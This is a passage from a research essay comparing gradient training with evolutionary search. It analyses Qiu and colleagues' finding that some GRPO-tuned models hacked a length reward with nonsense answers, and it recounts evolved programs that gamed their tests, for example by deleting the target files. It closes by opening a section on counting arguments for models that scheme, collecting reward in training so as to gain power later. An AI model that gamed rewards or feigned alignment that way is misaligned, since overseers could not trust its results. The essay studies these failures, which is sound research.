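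No published study appears to have trained the same network on any of these tests with both SGD and evolutionary search. Lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. Shah and colleagues' smallest networks have about 5,000 weights, and Such and colleagues evolved networks with over four million. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, training one agent by PPO takes about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the gradient-descent half of a comparison should be feasible even with hundreds of seeds.

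## Does evolutionary search exploit flawed rewards less than gradient training does?

Researchers have directly compared the two kinds of training for reward hacking, but not for shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues tuned a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers, using evolution strategies (ES) in some runs and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient-based reinforcement learning method common for language models, in others. Some of the GRPO models learned to answer in nonsense, but none of the ES models did.

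GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward rᵢ and compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then uses backpropagation to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

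### Short answers and nonsense

The reward for an answer y depended only on its length in characters and on the length of the shortest correct answer, s:

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|.

The training set had two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, so s was "8" and any single character earned the full reward. A model that answers "8" and a model that answers with some other single character therefore score equally well on this prompt, and inductive bias determines which one training finds.

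Both methods generated 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, with four random seeds per setting. Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty and with ten values of β between 0.01 and 1. They tested the tuned models on eight new prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and sampled 20 answers to each. The table shows the settings with a mean reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

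| Method | KL penalty β | Mean reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
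| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, so the first two rows probably understate how far GRPO drifts when the penalty is weak. This omission may be why the KL divergence is lower at β = 0 than at β = 0.0167, even though a larger penalty should reduce it.

Qiu and colleagues mark the settings where hacking occurred but don't report how many runs hacked the reward. Each average comes with a standard deviation, so presumably at least two of the four runs at each setting did not hack it. That would mean between two and four of the eight GRPO runs at the two weakest penalties hacked the reward, compared with none of the eight ES runs in the table. If both methods were equally prone to hacking, the chance of all the hacked runs being GRPO runs would be 23% with two hacked runs and 4% with four. The difference may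 well be real, but the experiment is too small to estimate how large it is.

GRPO also stopped producing nonsense when β rose from 0.01 to 0.0167, and at that setting its reward was close to the best ES result. Gradient training can therefore solve this task without exploiting the reward. ES was more practical because it needed no penalty, and so no search for the right β. Its results also varied much less between runs.

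None of the average rewards is close to the maximum of 1, which a model could reach by always producing nonsense of the right length. A mean reward of 0.919 corresponds to an average length error of about 160 characters, on questions whose shortest answers are mostly single words or numbers. Most ES answers scored near 1, so a minority must have been very long. ES may have stopped before there was pressure to eliminate those last long answers, whether with concise answers or with nonsense.

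The paper's ICML 2026 version keeps the claim, and its abstract lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES.

### Why ES might have avoided the nonsense

One of two explanations Qiu and colleagues give is that solutions close to a hacked one usually score poorly, so the hacked solution does badly when ES averages the reward over noisy copies.

Suppose an honest model scores 0.92 with or without noise, while a hacked model scores 1 but drops to 0 in a fraction f of its noisy copies. The hacked model's average is 1 − f, so ES favours the honest model only if f is above 8%. It would be easy to check whether real hacked models are this fragile by adding noise of the size ES used to the GRPO models that answer in nonsense and scoring them again. Qiu and colleagues do not report doing this. They cite work by Lehman and colleagues as evidence that ES is inherently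 less prone to hacking, but that work measured how well networks survive random changes to their weights, not whether they exploit a flawed reward.

The nonsense may not be fragile. The reward depends only on length, so a noisy copy that produces different nonsense of the same length keeps its full score, whereas a noisy copy of an honest model might write longer answers and lose reward.

The other explanation is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO samples each token at random, so every position is a new chance to produce a symbol that happens to raise the reward. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per token, about 3% of 300-token answers will contain such a symbol, and a group of 30 answers will contain about one on average. GRPO can then make that symbol more likely. ES instead adds noise to the weights, and the same noise applies to the whole answer. The GRPO results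 did vary more between runs, as this explanation predicts, but that doesn't show that token sampling caused the hacking.

Decoding may matter as much as the source of the noise. During ES training, each noisy copy answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A strange symbol with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore never appears unless the noise makes it the most likely token. GRPO has to sample, because it learns by comparing different answers from one model. So ES might have avoided learning the nonsense because its noisy copies rarely produced any, even if averaging over them contributed nothing.

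The methods also differ in that GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and ES does not. ES gives each noisy copy of the model one score for all its answers, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so under GRPO an exploit that works on one prompt can earn credit even if it doesn't help on others. At GRPO's lowest learning rates, its rewards stayed close to the original model's. It optimized the reward well only when the learning rate was high and β was low, and the nonsense also appeared at those settings.

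Researchers could test some of these differences separately without giving up gradients. Qiu and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning that explores by adding noise to the parameters. If gradient training with that kind of noise also avoided the nonsense, the exploration method would be the cause. If ES began to hack the reward once its noisy copies sampled their answers, greedy decoding would be the likelier cause. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward, but say this hypothesis still needs direct evidence.

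### Evolved programs and creatures that exploited their scores

Evolutionary search has a long record of reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from dozens of researchers. Babak Hodjat and Risto Miikkulainen, who co-wrote it, also worked with Qiu on the ES experiment.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

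Another example involves GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and keeping versions that pass more tests. The tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always output an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In a different experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every program in the population.

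These searches evolved code and bodies and didn't average over noise, so they don't test the explanation that Qiu and colleagues give for ES. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) provides a closer comparison, because it used a simple form of ES to train neural network weights on Atari games. In Q*bert, a player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. One network learned to jump off the edge whenever an enemy was next to it, because the enemy would follow. The network lost a life, but the points for the enemy's death earned it a new one, and it kept repeating this instead of finishing the level. Another network found a bug that made the cubes blink and raised the score to nearly a million. The same network failed to trigger the bug in most test games, so ES can favor an exploit that usually fails if it scores high enough when it works.

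A hack can also be unusually robust to mutation, as the empty list shows. Once a program returns an empty list on its first line, mutations to the rest of the code change nothing, whereas a mutation to almost any part of a correct sorting routine breaks it. A large population tends to gather where mutations do little harm, so it would favour the hack even if both programs passed every test. This tendency may protect against nonsense symbols, but it would make this kind of hacking more likely.

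Researchers remembered and reported these cases because they were surprising, so the cases don't show how often evolutionary search exploits a flawed score, or whether gradient training would do so more often on the same task. They do show that a search can exploit a flawed score without using gradients. In each case the exploit scored at least as well as the intended behaviour, and the search could reach it.

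### How far ES moves a model

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, and argue that models tuned with it are therefore less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They did not test guardrails, but several studies in 2026 examined what else changes when a model learns a task through ES or GRPO.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares ES with GRPO on two small models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks, using Qiu and colleagues' ES implementation and 200 training examples per task. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were three or four percentage points or less, but on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value, a Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. Qiu and colleagues had found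 ES clearly ahead on Countdown. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation may explain the conflict. If so, the comparison of reward hacking could be just as sensitive to these details.

They then tracked what a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot as it learned the Countdown puzzle. With ES, its Countdown accuracy had nearly levelled off by 200 iterations, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that was not part of the training, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, its HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

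Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of ES's weight changes. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth, while ES changed nearly all of them by more than that.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why ES moves so far. Many directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward. Along these, the standardized scores Zₙ are unrelated to the noise εₙ, so their products average to zero with a variance of about 1. Averaging N of them and multiplying by the step size α leaves a variance of α²/N for each parameter in each update. The steps add up like a random walk, so after T updates of d parameters the squared distance from the start is about

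‖Δθ‖² ≈ α²dT/N.

In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and the model had about 4 billion parameters. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.00 and 1.84. Almost all the movement under ES is therefore drift unrelated to the task.

The ES and GRPO updates were nearly at right angles, which doesn't necessarily mean that the methods learned different solutions. If the ES update contained the entire GRPO update, of length 1, plus a random walk of length 87, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be only about 0.01. Hoy and colleagues also mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions, and accuracy never dropped sharply along the way. We would expect both results if ES had found much the same improvement as GRPO and added a lot of noise, though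 they don't prove it.

The drift isn't always harmless, as it can change the model's answers on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, with no KL penalty for GRPO. On the first task, ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did (a KL divergence of 0.21 compared with 0.38), as Qiu and colleagues also found. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers on chemistry by 0.62 under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. Across three random seeds, the average shift on the other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, with large differences between seeds.

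The effect on general ability was mixed. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Low drift on the trained task is therefore poor evidence that ES leaves the rest of a model's behaviour, including any guardrails, unchanged.

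### The dispute over forgetting

Ba and colleagues dispute that moving a model's weights a long way has to cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder problems. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. They then undid every weight change of 0.0015 or less, which was 78% to 93% of the changes ES had made, and accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same.

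They also tested the three GSM8K models on five other tasks. For all three, the average share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts rose under ES and fell under GRPO. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set rather than broad forgetting.

That is plausible, but Ba and colleagues changed the task, the training set and the tests at the same time, so their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Some scores also fell under ES. With one attempt per question, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 27.6% to 24.9% on HotpotQA, a reading test, and GRPO did about as badly. The largest model became slightly worse with ES on GSM8K itself, from 91.8% to 91.0%, so any lack of damage elsewhere may be because ES taught it little.

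The random-walk formula could reconcile some of these results. The distance keeps growing with the number of updates, even after the model has stopped improving. Training past that point adds drift and no benefit, which fits the decline that Abdi and colleagues saw after 200 iterations. Similarly, Hoy and colleagues found that 300 ES updates per task gave higher accuracy than 100 when the model learned each task alone. When it learned all four in turn, 300 updates clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks, while 100 did not. A smaller step size or a larger population would also reduce the drift. So forgetting may depend more on these settings than on whether the method uses gradients.

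### Which answers a model can still find

The comparison that bears most closely on nonsense answers concerns how varied a model's answers remain. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer and fewer of them. Ba and colleagues cite an approximation for a simple model that stores a separate score for each action:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log pₐ, pₐAₐ),

where H is the entropy (the spread of the probabilities), η is the step size, pₐ is the probability of action a and Aₐ is how much better than average its reward is. If the likely actions also earn above-average rewards, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls.

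The usual way to detect this is to give a model K attempts at each question and count the questions it gets right at least once, a measure called Pass@K. Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each question half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts, the first model still solves only one question, but the second almost certainly solves both.

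Across the three models trained on GSM8K, GRPO usually gained more at one attempt, but at 16 and 32 attempts it fell below the untrained model in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES mostly improved at both. For the Llama model, the averages over six tasks were:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
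| ES | 45.9% | 75.8% | 80.4% |

The gap was smaller on the harder mathematics problems, where ES scored 78.9% and GRPO scored 78.0% with 32 attempts. These scores are averages over four tests, two of which have only 30 questions each, so one question on either of those two moves the average by 0.8 points.

Ba and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If N noisy copies solve a question with probabilities p₁ to p_N and each makes one attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)…(1 − p_N). This is never lower than the probability for N attempts by one model with the same average success rate. For example, if one copy always succeeds and another never does, the probability is 100%, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time. But users get the single model to which the noise was added, not the noisy copies, so the advantage carries over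 only if that model's success rates stay close enough to those of the better copies.

If GRPO concentrates probability more strongly than ES, it could turn an occasional nonsense answer into the model's usual one. This would fit the conciseness results, including the success of a KL penalty, which discourages such a shift. An ES model could then still give some nonsense answers without them becoming its usual response. Nobody has tested this link, and Ba and colleagues measured correct answers, not exploits.

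### What the case shows about the optimizer

No independent study appears to have repeated the conciseness experiment. Abdi, Hoy, Ba and their colleagues all rewarded correct answers, which leaves less to exploit, and they did not set out to measure reward hacking. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO improved accuracy on all four tasks without a KL penalty, so omitting the penalty does not by itself ruin a model when the reward is sound.

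*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares GRPO with an evolutionary search on rewards that models can exploit, using the same reward function for both. GRPO updates a model's weights, but the evolutionary search changes written strategies. A language model combines two strategies and alters the result, and the search keeps the strategies that score highest. Because the two methods differ in what they change as well as how they search, the comparison can't settle whether evolving a model's weights makes hacking less likely.

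The evidence supports only the claim that, on one task with two training prompts, a particular version of ES avoided a hack that GRPO sometimes learned when its penalty was weak. It is poor evidence that gradients cause reward hacking, because GRPO avoided the hack with a slightly larger penalty, other evolutionary searches have readily exploited flaws in their scores, and ES also follows an estimate of a gradient. ES's averaging over noisy weights, its greedy decoding and its weaker tendency to concentrate probability could each explain the difference, and a gradient method could adopt at least the first.

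The experiment also provides little evidence about how a model first acquires its preferences. Both methods started from the same Qwen model, which gradient descent had already trained to answer questions in ordinary language. When Qiu and colleagues asked for the sum of 3 and 5, that model already gave "8" a far higher probability than a stray symbol. ES only had to shorten an answer the model had learned through gradient descent. If an evolutionary search started from random weights with the same reward for length, nothing would steer it toward "8" over any other single character.

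## When does a failure to replicate count as evidence for a particular bias?

The conciseness experiment is weak evidence about gradients because ES and GRPO differed in so many ways. The same problem arises whenever a failure appears under SGD but not under another method. SGD may have a bias towards the failure, but the other method may also never have learned the task, or may have used a different kind of model, objective or way of exploring. Or both methods may produce the failure, and the researchers made too few runs to see it under the other method.

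### Explanations that do not involve SGD

Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, requires competence, so an agent that keeps falling into pits in CoinRun doesn't show it. If an evolutionary search produces weak agents, the failure disappears because they lack competence, which isn't evidence that the search has a different bias. Similarly, a classifier that has learned neither the shortcut nor the intended feature doesn't lose accuracy when the shortcut stops working.

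Changing the objective can remove the failure even if the optimizer stays the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives, the average reward over training levels and the worst-case regret, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward on a level. Suppose an agent that always goes right misses the coin on 2% of levels and earns a reward of 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.98, so training that gets within 2% of the best average may well keep it. But its worst-case regret is 1, the largest possible, however rare those levels are.

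The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods misgeneralized less but did not always find the policy the theorem describes. An evolutionary search that scored candidates by their worst level might therefore avoid a failure that occurs when SGD maximizes the average, but SGD might also avoid it if given the same score.

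Evolutionary search may also be biased. A large population tends to gather at robust settings, so if the failure needs fragile ones, evolved networks will rarely show it. SGD-trained networks could then be typical of all the networks that fit the data, and the evolved ones could be the exception. Comparing only two optimizers cannot show which of them is unusual.

### Why a lookup table is a poor comparison

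Tabular learners need separate treatment because they usually avoid goal misgeneralization for a reason unrelated to SGD. The table entry for a state the learner never visits keeps its initial value, so a plain table cannot carry a learned goal into new situations.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. During training the coin is always in cell 5 and gives a reward of 1. If each state records the agent's cell and the coin's cell, and the discount is 0.9, after training the value of moving right from cell 3 is 0.9 and the value of moving left is 0.729.

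If the coin is now moved to cell 1, the agent faces states it has never visited. If the table started at zero, all the entries for those states are still zero, so the agent's moves depend on how it breaks ties rather than on a learned goal. If it breaks ties at random, it reaches the coin half the time. Many programs instead take the first of the tied actions in their list, in which case the agent always finds the coin if "left" comes first and always misses it if "right" does.

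Suppose the programmer had left the coin's position out of the state. After the same training, the entries for cells 2, 3 and 4 would apply wherever the coin is, so the agent would always go right. It would behave just like a network that has learned the wrong goal, but it could never have learned the right one because it cannot perceive the coin. So whether a table shows the failure can depend entirely on how the programmer describes the state.

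In larger problems an agent may never encounter the same state twice, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a policy based on a table would then do no better than random. Networks behave differently because they respond to similar inputs in similar ways. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), a deep Q-network trained with the goal in one place kept heading there after the goal had moved. When the agent is in the same cell, the pictures of the grid before and after the move differ only in where the goal is, so the network treated them much alike.

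Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural-network agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that never appeared in training. For each agent, they scored every object using some of that agent's choices. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The choices were fairly consistent, even though training had left them open and a table of maze images would have had no entries for them.

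Good performance by a table-based agent can also mislead. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such an agent that always starts training in the same cell of a grid and is then tested from other cells. Exploring those cells during training can help it do well on the test, but it may then be using what it learned there rather than extending a goal to somewhere new.

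A comparison with a table can still help to show that a failure depends on sharing what is learned between situations.

### Tests that separate two explanations

Philosophers of science use the term robustness analysis for checking whether a result persists when researchers detect it by different means. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach asks which differences between those means matter. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown first suspected that the unusual shape of the plant's pollen caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals to rule out a vital force in organic matter, and the particles still moved.

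These experiments were alike in most respects, and a fault in the shared method could have spoiled all of them. Schupbach therefore rejects accounts that require the tests to be statistically independent. In his view, a new test is useful if it distinguishes the hypothesis from a rival that earlier tests had not ruled out. We should strongly expect the result if the hypothesis is true, and strongly expect not to see it if the rival is true.

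By this standard, replacing a network with a table is a poor test, since we would expect the failure to disappear whether or not SGD is biased. Evolving the weights of the same network is more informative, even though it changes less.

Most of Schupbach's cases concern results that persist when the method changes, but he also discusses one that did not. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes. Scientists concluded that these were artefacts after finding that they appeared only with some methods of sample preparation. An alignment finding that appears only under SGD could likewise be an artefact of the optimizer, but to show that, researchers would have to change the optimizer while keeping the rest of the system the same.

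Schupbach also works out how much a successful test should raise confidence in a hypothesis. When the explanations exclude one another, the increase depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Checking that the evolved agents are competent can therefore raise confidence a lot if they might have been weak, but very little if they obviously play well. Philosophers still dispute how much evidence robustness analysis provides (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023, *Robustness analysis*). *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the tests are models, which matters if small networks stand in for large ones.

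### An example with numbers

Suppose a failure appears under SGD but not under a second method, and there are four possible explanations: SGD is biased towards the failure, the second method never became competent, the model class changed, or the objective changed. For simplicity, assume that exactly one is true and that each starts with a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule gives

P(H|E) = P(H)P(E|H) / Σ P(Hᵢ)P(E|Hᵢ),

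where E is the absence of the failure and the sum runs over the four explanations.

If the absence has probability 0.8 under each explanation, all four stay at 25%. Suppose the researchers then repeat the comparison with the same network and matched training scores, and the failure is still absent. This result is unlikely under incompetence or a changed model class, say 0.1 for each. Under a changed objective, say it is 0.5, because two methods can reach the same training score while optimizing different things, as when SGD minimizes the logistic loss and evolution maximizes accuracy.

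| Explanation | Probability of the absence, first comparison | Updated probability | Probability of the absence, matched comparison | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD bias | 0.8 | 25% | 0.8 | 53% |
| Incompetence | 0.8 | 25% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Different model class | 0.8 | 25% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Different objective | 0.8 | 25% | 0.5 | 33% |

The 53% probability of SGD bias is 0.8/1.5. If the researchers also matched the objective, and this reduced the 0.5 to 0.1, the probability would rise to 73%. If the failure had instead returned in the matched comparison, the probability would have fallen to 8%.

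These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on which explanations we include. Suppose we add a bias in evolutionary search against the failure, start all five explanations at 20%, and assume the new one predicts the absence with probability 0.8 throughout. SGD bias then reaches only 35% after the matched comparison, the same as the new explanation. Matching more conditions won't show which of the two is right, because under both the difference comes from the optimizers.

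### How many runs are enough

The example treats the absence as a fact, but a failure that never appears in 20 runs may just be uncommon. If its true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If a behaviour appears in none of 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% bound. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without the behaviour, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Some behaviours are that rare. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a preference for shape over colour in only one of 512 agents.

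The number of runs needed also depends on how often SGD produces the failure. If 3 of 20 SGD runs fail and none of 20 evolved runs do, chance alone would put all three failures among the SGD runs about 12% of the time. At least five SGD runs would have to fail to bring this below 5%. If SGD fails nearly every time, a few evolved runs are enough to show a difference. Each run has to be a separately trained network, so testing one evolved agent on 20 mazes counts as one run, although it gives a better estimate of how that agent behaves.

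### A crossed experiment

A better experiment would train several architectures with each optimizer. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Error, Different Function* for forecasts of how much share prices vary. They combined four architectures with three optimizers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that adjusts whole matrices of weights together. They trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times. In another 36 runs, they gave the optimizers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order.

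In 11 of the 12 comparisons with shared starting points, changing the optimizer moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as rerunning either optimizer did. All three optimizers use gradients, so these results don't show what gradients contribute, but much of the design would carry over to evolutionary search.

The results also show that someone who tested only one architecture could mistake its result for a general property of the optimizer. In the 13-run comparison, switching between Adam and Muon moved a fully connected network's predictions about twice as far as the average for repeated runs, but a transformer's only 1.13 times as far. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose shares for a portfolio, the SGD forecasts required the least trading with convolutional and recurrent networks, but the Muon forecasts required the least with fully connected networks.

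Finding no significant difference in scores is not enough to show that competence is matched. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no significant difference in forecasting error, but only 31 passed an equivalence test, which checked whether their average errors differed by less than 0.005 (under 1% of the error itself). Researchers comparing SGD with evolution should choose such a margin in advance and test for equivalence. They should also test skills separately in the new conditions, for example by checking whether CoinRun agents still get past obstacles when the coin has moved, and report how many runs never reached the required score.

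Guess and Check can then show which optimizer is unusual. If random networks that fit the training data fail as often as SGD-trained ones, evolutionary search is the exception. If they fail as rarely as evolved ones, SGD is contributing to the failures. The comparison requires a tiny training set and, as Peleg and Hein's correction showed, a sensible initialization for SGD.

Evolution strategies (ES) offer a further test because the experimenter can vary their noise. With the same objective and starting weights, a failure caused by following the gradient should also appear under low-noise ES, and it may fade as the noise grows. If the failure does not appear even at the lowest noise, researchers should look for another difference between the methods, such as how they sample the data or how long they train. The comparison could also include a genetic algorithm that selects by rank.

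### Description length under two kinds of search

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) provide a partial model for such an experiment in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They trained small recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings from a formal language, such as a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they started with a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities were already essentially correct, then trained it further to see whether its predictions stayed correct.

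Their preferred objective is the minimum description length,

|H| + |D : H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D : H| is the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. The second term is equivalent to the usual loss. To calculate the first, they encode the network's structure and write each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short code, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and has a long one. The standard L1 and L2 penalties, which add up the weights' absolute values or squares, would count the smaller number as the cheaper of the two.

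They tried several objectives with both a genetic algorithm and gradient descent. The table covers the three languages they used with both methods when only the weights and biases could change. It shows how far the final loss on a near-exhaustive test set was above the best possible value.

| Search and penalty | Equal a's and b's | Equal a's, b's and c's | Balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, description length | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
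| Genetic, L1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Genetic, L2 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Genetic, no penalty but a size limit | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Gradient, L1 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Gradient, no penalty | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

On balanced brackets, both methods produced networks worse than the best possible unless the objective included description length. The golden network used for gradient descent already had an excess of 0.8%, and training without a penalty raised it only slightly. With the genetic algorithm, including description length kept the excess at 0.1%. Including it also gave the lowest test loss on all six languages when the algorithm could change the architecture. Overfitting here therefore doesn't require gradient descent, and changing the objective can prevent it.

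Abudy and colleagues go further and say that description length selects perfect solutions independently of the optimization algorithm. They did not test this with gradient descent, because code length has no useful derivative. The crossed design therefore lacks the combination needed to test the claim, description length with gradient descent. Researchers could approximate that test by using both gradient descent and evolutionary search to optimize a smooth approximation to description length.

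With L1 and L2 penalties, gradient descent appears to do worse than the genetic algorithm, but the two methods reached different training scores. With L2 on balanced brackets, gradient descent ended 1.2% above the best possible value on the training data, and the genetic algorithm ended 0.5% below it. Gradient descent may have given up more accuracy to reduce the penalty. Without a penalty, the two methods ended with similar scores.

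Changing the model class had a much larger effect. Without a penalty, the genetic algorithm's excess loss on balanced brackets was 1.3% when it could change only the weights and biases, and 15.1% when it could also add units and connections. Most of the gap between that 15.1% and gradient descent's 1.0% therefore comes from letting the network grow, but comparing only those two figures would have made evolution look far more prone to overfitting.

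The results come from one random seed. Because training began with golden networks, they show whether a method keeps a good solution, not whether it would find one. The genetic algorithm's overfitted networks also scored better on the training data than the golden ones, so the algorithm wasn't selecting between equally good fits. A comparison of inductive biases would need several starting points and solutions with equal training scores. It could reuse this experiment's known right answer, near-exhaustive test set and explicit definition of complexity.

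### An optimizer effect may have nothing to do with simplicity

Suppose that in the crossed experiment, SGD-trained networks show the failure, evolved and random ones don't, and everything else matches. The optimizer must then be responsible, but the result doesn't reveal which property of the solutions it favours.

Many different biases could explain a failure to replicate. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, discuss preferences for small weights, for solutions near the starting point and for flat regions of the loss. They also trained networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, forgot less and used fewer dimensions in their internal representations than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam. *The Anatomy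 of Implicit Bias* (2026) lists curvature, gradient noise and the path of training among the usual explanations of optimizer differences. *Identity Crisis* (2019) reported that different optimizers reached different solutions with minimal training loss, and that these solutions made very different predictions on test inputs.

Cortesi and colleagues tested one such explanation. They continued training a fully connected, SGD-trained network at a tenth of the original learning rate. The largest curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85, while the loss kept falling. The larger steps had been keeping SGD out of sharply curved regions. This is a bias of the optimizer, but the functions in flatter regions don't necessarily have shorter descriptions.

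The earlier linear model, with one feature three times as strong as the other, shows that an optimizer effect can arise without any difference in simplicity. Models found by gradient descent relied on the strong feature more often than models found by random sampling, because larger feature values produce larger gradients. Either feature can separate the classes with a single threshold, so by that measure they are equally simple.

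The strong feature is simpler by another measure, because it reaches the same margin with a third of the weight. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the result could describe this preference as simplicity or as something else, so researchers need to choose the measure before training.

They could then build two versions of each task, one where the shortcut is simpler by the chosen measure and one where the intended feature is. The features' strength and how easily an untrained network detects them should be the same in both versions. If SGD favours simplicity, networks trained with it should use the shortcut more often than randomly sampled networks in the first version and less often in the second. If they use it more often than randomly sampled networks in both, some other property of the shortcut is causing the difference.

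## Which priors do the counting and simplicity arguments about scheming assume?

A schemer and a model with the intended goal can have identical training records, so anyone who argues that SGD is likely to produce the schemer has to assume something about inductive bias. Some published arguments count goals, while others count functions, programs or parameter settings. These counts can give different answers, as counting settings and counting functions did for the 27-setting unit.

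Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that could earn high reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its actions. A "training saint" wants to collect gold coins during the episode. A model with a misgeneralized goal wants something else that closely tracks the coins in training. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time, and collects coins only because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

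### Counting goals

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. To earn high reward, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
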